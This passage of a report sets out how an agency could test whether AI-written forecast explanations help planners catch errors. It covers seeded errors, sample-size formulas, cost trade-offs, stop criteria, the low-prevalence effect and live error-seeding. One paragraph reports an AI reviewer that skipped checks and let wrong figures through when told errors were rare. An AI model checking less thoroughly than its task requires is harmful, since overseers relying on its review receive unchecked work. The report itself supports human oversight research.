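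The forecasters were 24 language models. In the simulated cities, all of them overestimated rare events, with average forecasts from 5% to 30% for events whose average probability was 1.5%. The forecasts' 75th percentiles were also too low. Outcomes should exceed the 75th percentile 25% of the time, but they did so 56% of the time in the strategy game at 150 turns ahead, and 82% of the time in real data on historical measles cases in the United States at 20 weeks ahead.

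Lee and colleagues did not test planners or written explanations. A US intelligence research programme called FOCUS set a precedent for testing people on simulated cases in 2017, when it proposed having forecasters read reports of computer-played Civilization games. But a relief official has no experience of an invented world, so they can't use what they know about real farmers and traders to question an explanation. Simulated cases are therefore useful alongside disguised real ones but can't replace them.

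### Measures and number of planners

Before the first session, the organiser should write down what the trial will measure and which results would stop the launch. The main measures are the share of seeded errors that planners query and the share of sound forecasts they query. The organiser can use these to calculate sensitivity and the criterion. Reviewers who don't know which group a planner was in should judge whether each query named the actual fault. The organiser can also record planners' confidence and satisfaction, but good ratings shouldn't count as success.

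The number of planners depends on the smallest improvement worth detecting. Suppose planners catch 50% of errors without explanations and the agency wants to detect a rise to 65%. It accepts a 5% risk of finding a difference where there is none, and wants an 80% chance (the "power") of finding a real one. Those choices give the values 1.96 and 0.84 in this formula for the judgements needed per group:

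n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.50 × 0.50 + 0.65 × 0.35] ÷ (0.65 − 0.50)² ≈ 170

These must be independent judgements, but ten judgements by one planner are not independent, because some people are more careful than others. If the correlation between one person's judgements is 0.1, the agency has to multiply by:

1 + (10 − 1) × 0.1 = 1.9

That makes about 320 judgements, or 33 planners per group with 10 seeded errors each. Four groups need 132 planners.

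Giving each planner more errors to find only slightly reduces the number of planners needed. With 20 errors each, the agency would still need 25 people per group, and no number of errors would bring that below 17. An agency with only 40 planners could run two groups of 20, but it could reliably detect only a rise in the share of errors caught from 50% to about 69%.

Planners may catch far fewer than half of the errors to begin with. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients and caught about a quarter to a third of the planted errors. A starting rate that low would barely change the size of the trial, because detecting a rise from 30% to 45% takes about 160 independent judgements.

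If all planners see the same 10 errors, the result may depend on those particular errors. It is safer to draw each planner's 10 from a pool of 50, with 10 of each kind. Each planner would then see two of each kind, which is too few to compare the groups reliably on any one kind. The analysis should also allow for some cases being easier than others, as Lukassen and colleagues' statistical models did.

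Finding no significant difference does not show that explanations are safe. With 33 planners per group, the margin of error on the difference in errors caught is about ±11 percentage points, so a trial could miss a 10-point drop in the share of errors caught. Narrowing the margin to ±5 points would take nearly 150 planners per group.

### Weighing missed errors against false alarms

Suppose the trial compares explanation A, a smooth paragraph, with explanation B, a list of steps that includes the case against the forecast. The table applies invented results for each to 200 forecasts, 10 of them wrong.

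| | Explanation A | Explanation B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong forecasts missed | 6 | 3 |
| Right forecasts queried | 19 | 40 |
| Cost when ordering screws ($150 per missed error, $30 per false alarm) | $1,470 | $1,650 |
| Cost when ordering food aid ($50,000 per missed error, $200 per false alarm) | $303,800 | $158,000 |

Explanation B leads to three fewer missed errors than A but 21 more false alarms, so it is better whenever a missed error does more than seven times as much harm as a false alarm. The relief agency should therefore choose B, and the firm ordering screws should choose A.

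That ratio depends on how common errors are. If 1% of forecasts were wrong instead of 5%, B would be better only if a missed error were more than about 36 times as bad. So the agency should use the error rate it expects in real work, not the 25% in the trial.

An agency may also need to set separate costs for missing forecasts that are too high and missing those that are too low. Failing to catch a high forecast wastes food and money, while failing to catch a low one leaves people hungry. An agency that doesn't want to put a price on hunger can count the people left without food and decide how many analyst hours it would spend to prevent one such case.

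Time saved belongs in the same calculation. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, proposes a break-even cost, which is the time saved per task divided by the extra errors per task. In Lijo's example, a tool saves 18 minutes per task but lets through three extra errors per hundred tasks:

18 ÷ 0.03 = 600 minutes

The tool is worth using only if an error takes less than 600 minutes to deal with later. To measure the extra errors, someone has to audit finished work without knowing which of it was done with the tool.

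An explanation that halves review time may have done so by leading planners to skip checks, so a saving in time can be a warning sign. Lijo had an AI reviewer check drafts containing nine figures each. When the reviewer was told that errors were ten times rarer than they really were, it checked seven fewer figures per draft and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of drafts, compared with none when it was given the true rate.

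### Results that should stop the launch

The agency should not introduce the explanations if any of these happens:

- Planners accept more seeded errors with the explanation than with the forecast alone.
- The explanation raises acceptance, but planners tell right forecasts from wrong ones no better than with the uninformative text.
- Planners become more confident in forecasts that contain seeded errors.
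- Planners catch more errors overall but clearly fewer of one dangerous kind, such as missing links.
- Missed errors and false alarms together cost more than with the forecast alone, at the error rate expected in real work.
- Planners with no forecast make better decisions than planners with a forecast and an explanation.
- The margin of error is too wide to rule out a harmful drop in errors caught.

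If the system fails the trial but the forecast alone does well, the agency can use the forecast without the explanation while the builder tries another design. After a result in the last category, the agency needs more planners or more test cases.

### When errors become rare

A good trial result may not last, because people miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

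*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. Making targets rare made people much less willing to report them (a shift of 1.8 standard deviations in the criterion) but had no reliable effect on sensitivity. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, so the average shift may be exaggerated. Professionals, such as radiologists and airport screeners, did not differ reliably from novices.

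These experiments involved looking for objects in images, so they can only suggest what happens when people read forecasts. Suppose planners in the trial catch 65% of errors and query 20% of sound forecasts, which gives a d' of 1.23. Suppose also that in real work, where errors are rare, they become less suspicious and query only 5% of sound forecasts. With the same d', they would catch 34% of errors.

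Feedback can make this worse. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift in studies where people learned after every image whether they were right, probably because the feedback nearly always confirmed that there was nothing to find. A planner who keeps hearing that the forecasts were fine may likewise stop looking for mistakes.

### Testing after launch

Airports already plant errors in real work through Threat Image Projection, which adds pictures of fictitious weapons or explosives to X-rays of passengers' bags (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026, *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*). When a screener spots one, the system immediately reveals that it was fictitious. The UK's Department for Transport lists the approved collection of images in *Threat image projection library software*.

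A forecasting agency could use the same method:

1. The software adds an error to a copy of a forecast and keeps the sound version. It holds orders based on any forecast until the planner has finished reviewing it, so a delay doesn't give the copy away.
2. The planner accepts or queries the copy.
3. The software immediately reveals the error and shows the sound version, and the planner makes a new decision.
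4. If the planner hasn't decided by the end of the day, the software withdraws the copy.
5. A duty officer who has a list of all the seeded errors can withdraw them at once in an emergency.

Planners should know that the agency deliberately puts errors in some forecasts, and they should not pass on a forecast before reviewing it. If one of these errors reaches a supplier or another agency, the organiser should stop the testing until the software is fixed.

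Seeded errors may also keep planners alert. Becker and colleagues asked students to find rare letters among similar shapes. In one experiment, the students found 68% of the letters normally and 76% when the researchers added displays that always contained one, with no significant increase in false alarms. But when all the added displays contained the same letter, students got no better at finding the other letter. An agency that seeds only wrong numbers may therefore not help its planners detect missing links.

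In other studies, people found more of the targets but also raised more false alarms. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, ran an experiment in which 290 people looked for cancerous blood cells on a commercial platform. A third of the images had known answers and came with feedback. When half of those images showed cancerous cells, instead of a fifth, people missed fewer cancerous cells among the remaining images but raised more false alarms. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Wolfe and colleagues to improve the detection of rare targets. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and they also increased false alarms.

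Having a second person review each forecast may work as well. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that inserting test images did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each image. The agency could have a second planner review the few forecasts where an error would do the most harm.

Bonuses for accuracy become less effective as the system improves. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) gives the accuracy of the final work as:

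accuracy = 1 − p × (1 − q)

If 5% of the AI's forecasts are wrong, a planner who works harder and catches 80% of the errors instead of 50% raises accuracy from 97.5% to 99%. If 0.5% are wrong, the same effort raises accuracy only from 99.75% to 99.9%, so an accuracy bonus would have to be ten times as large to reward the effort equally. The agency can avoid this problem by paying planners to catch seeded errors, because it controls how many it seeds. Extra pay won't fully offset the rarity of errors, though. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, unequal rewards improved the detection of rare targets, but how often a target appeared had a stronger effect than its reward.

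Live testing produces results slowly. A catch rate based on ten seeded errors a year has a margin of error of about ±31 percentage points, so the agency should combine results across planners and years before drawing conclusions about anyone.

The trial should also include an audit of a random sample of accepted forecasts, because real errors may be of a kind nobody thought to seed. Finding no errors in a small sample is weak evidence that errors are rare. By the standard calculation, which Lijo applies to AI drafts, planners would need to audit about 300 forecasts in a row without finding an error to be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of accepted forecasts contain one.
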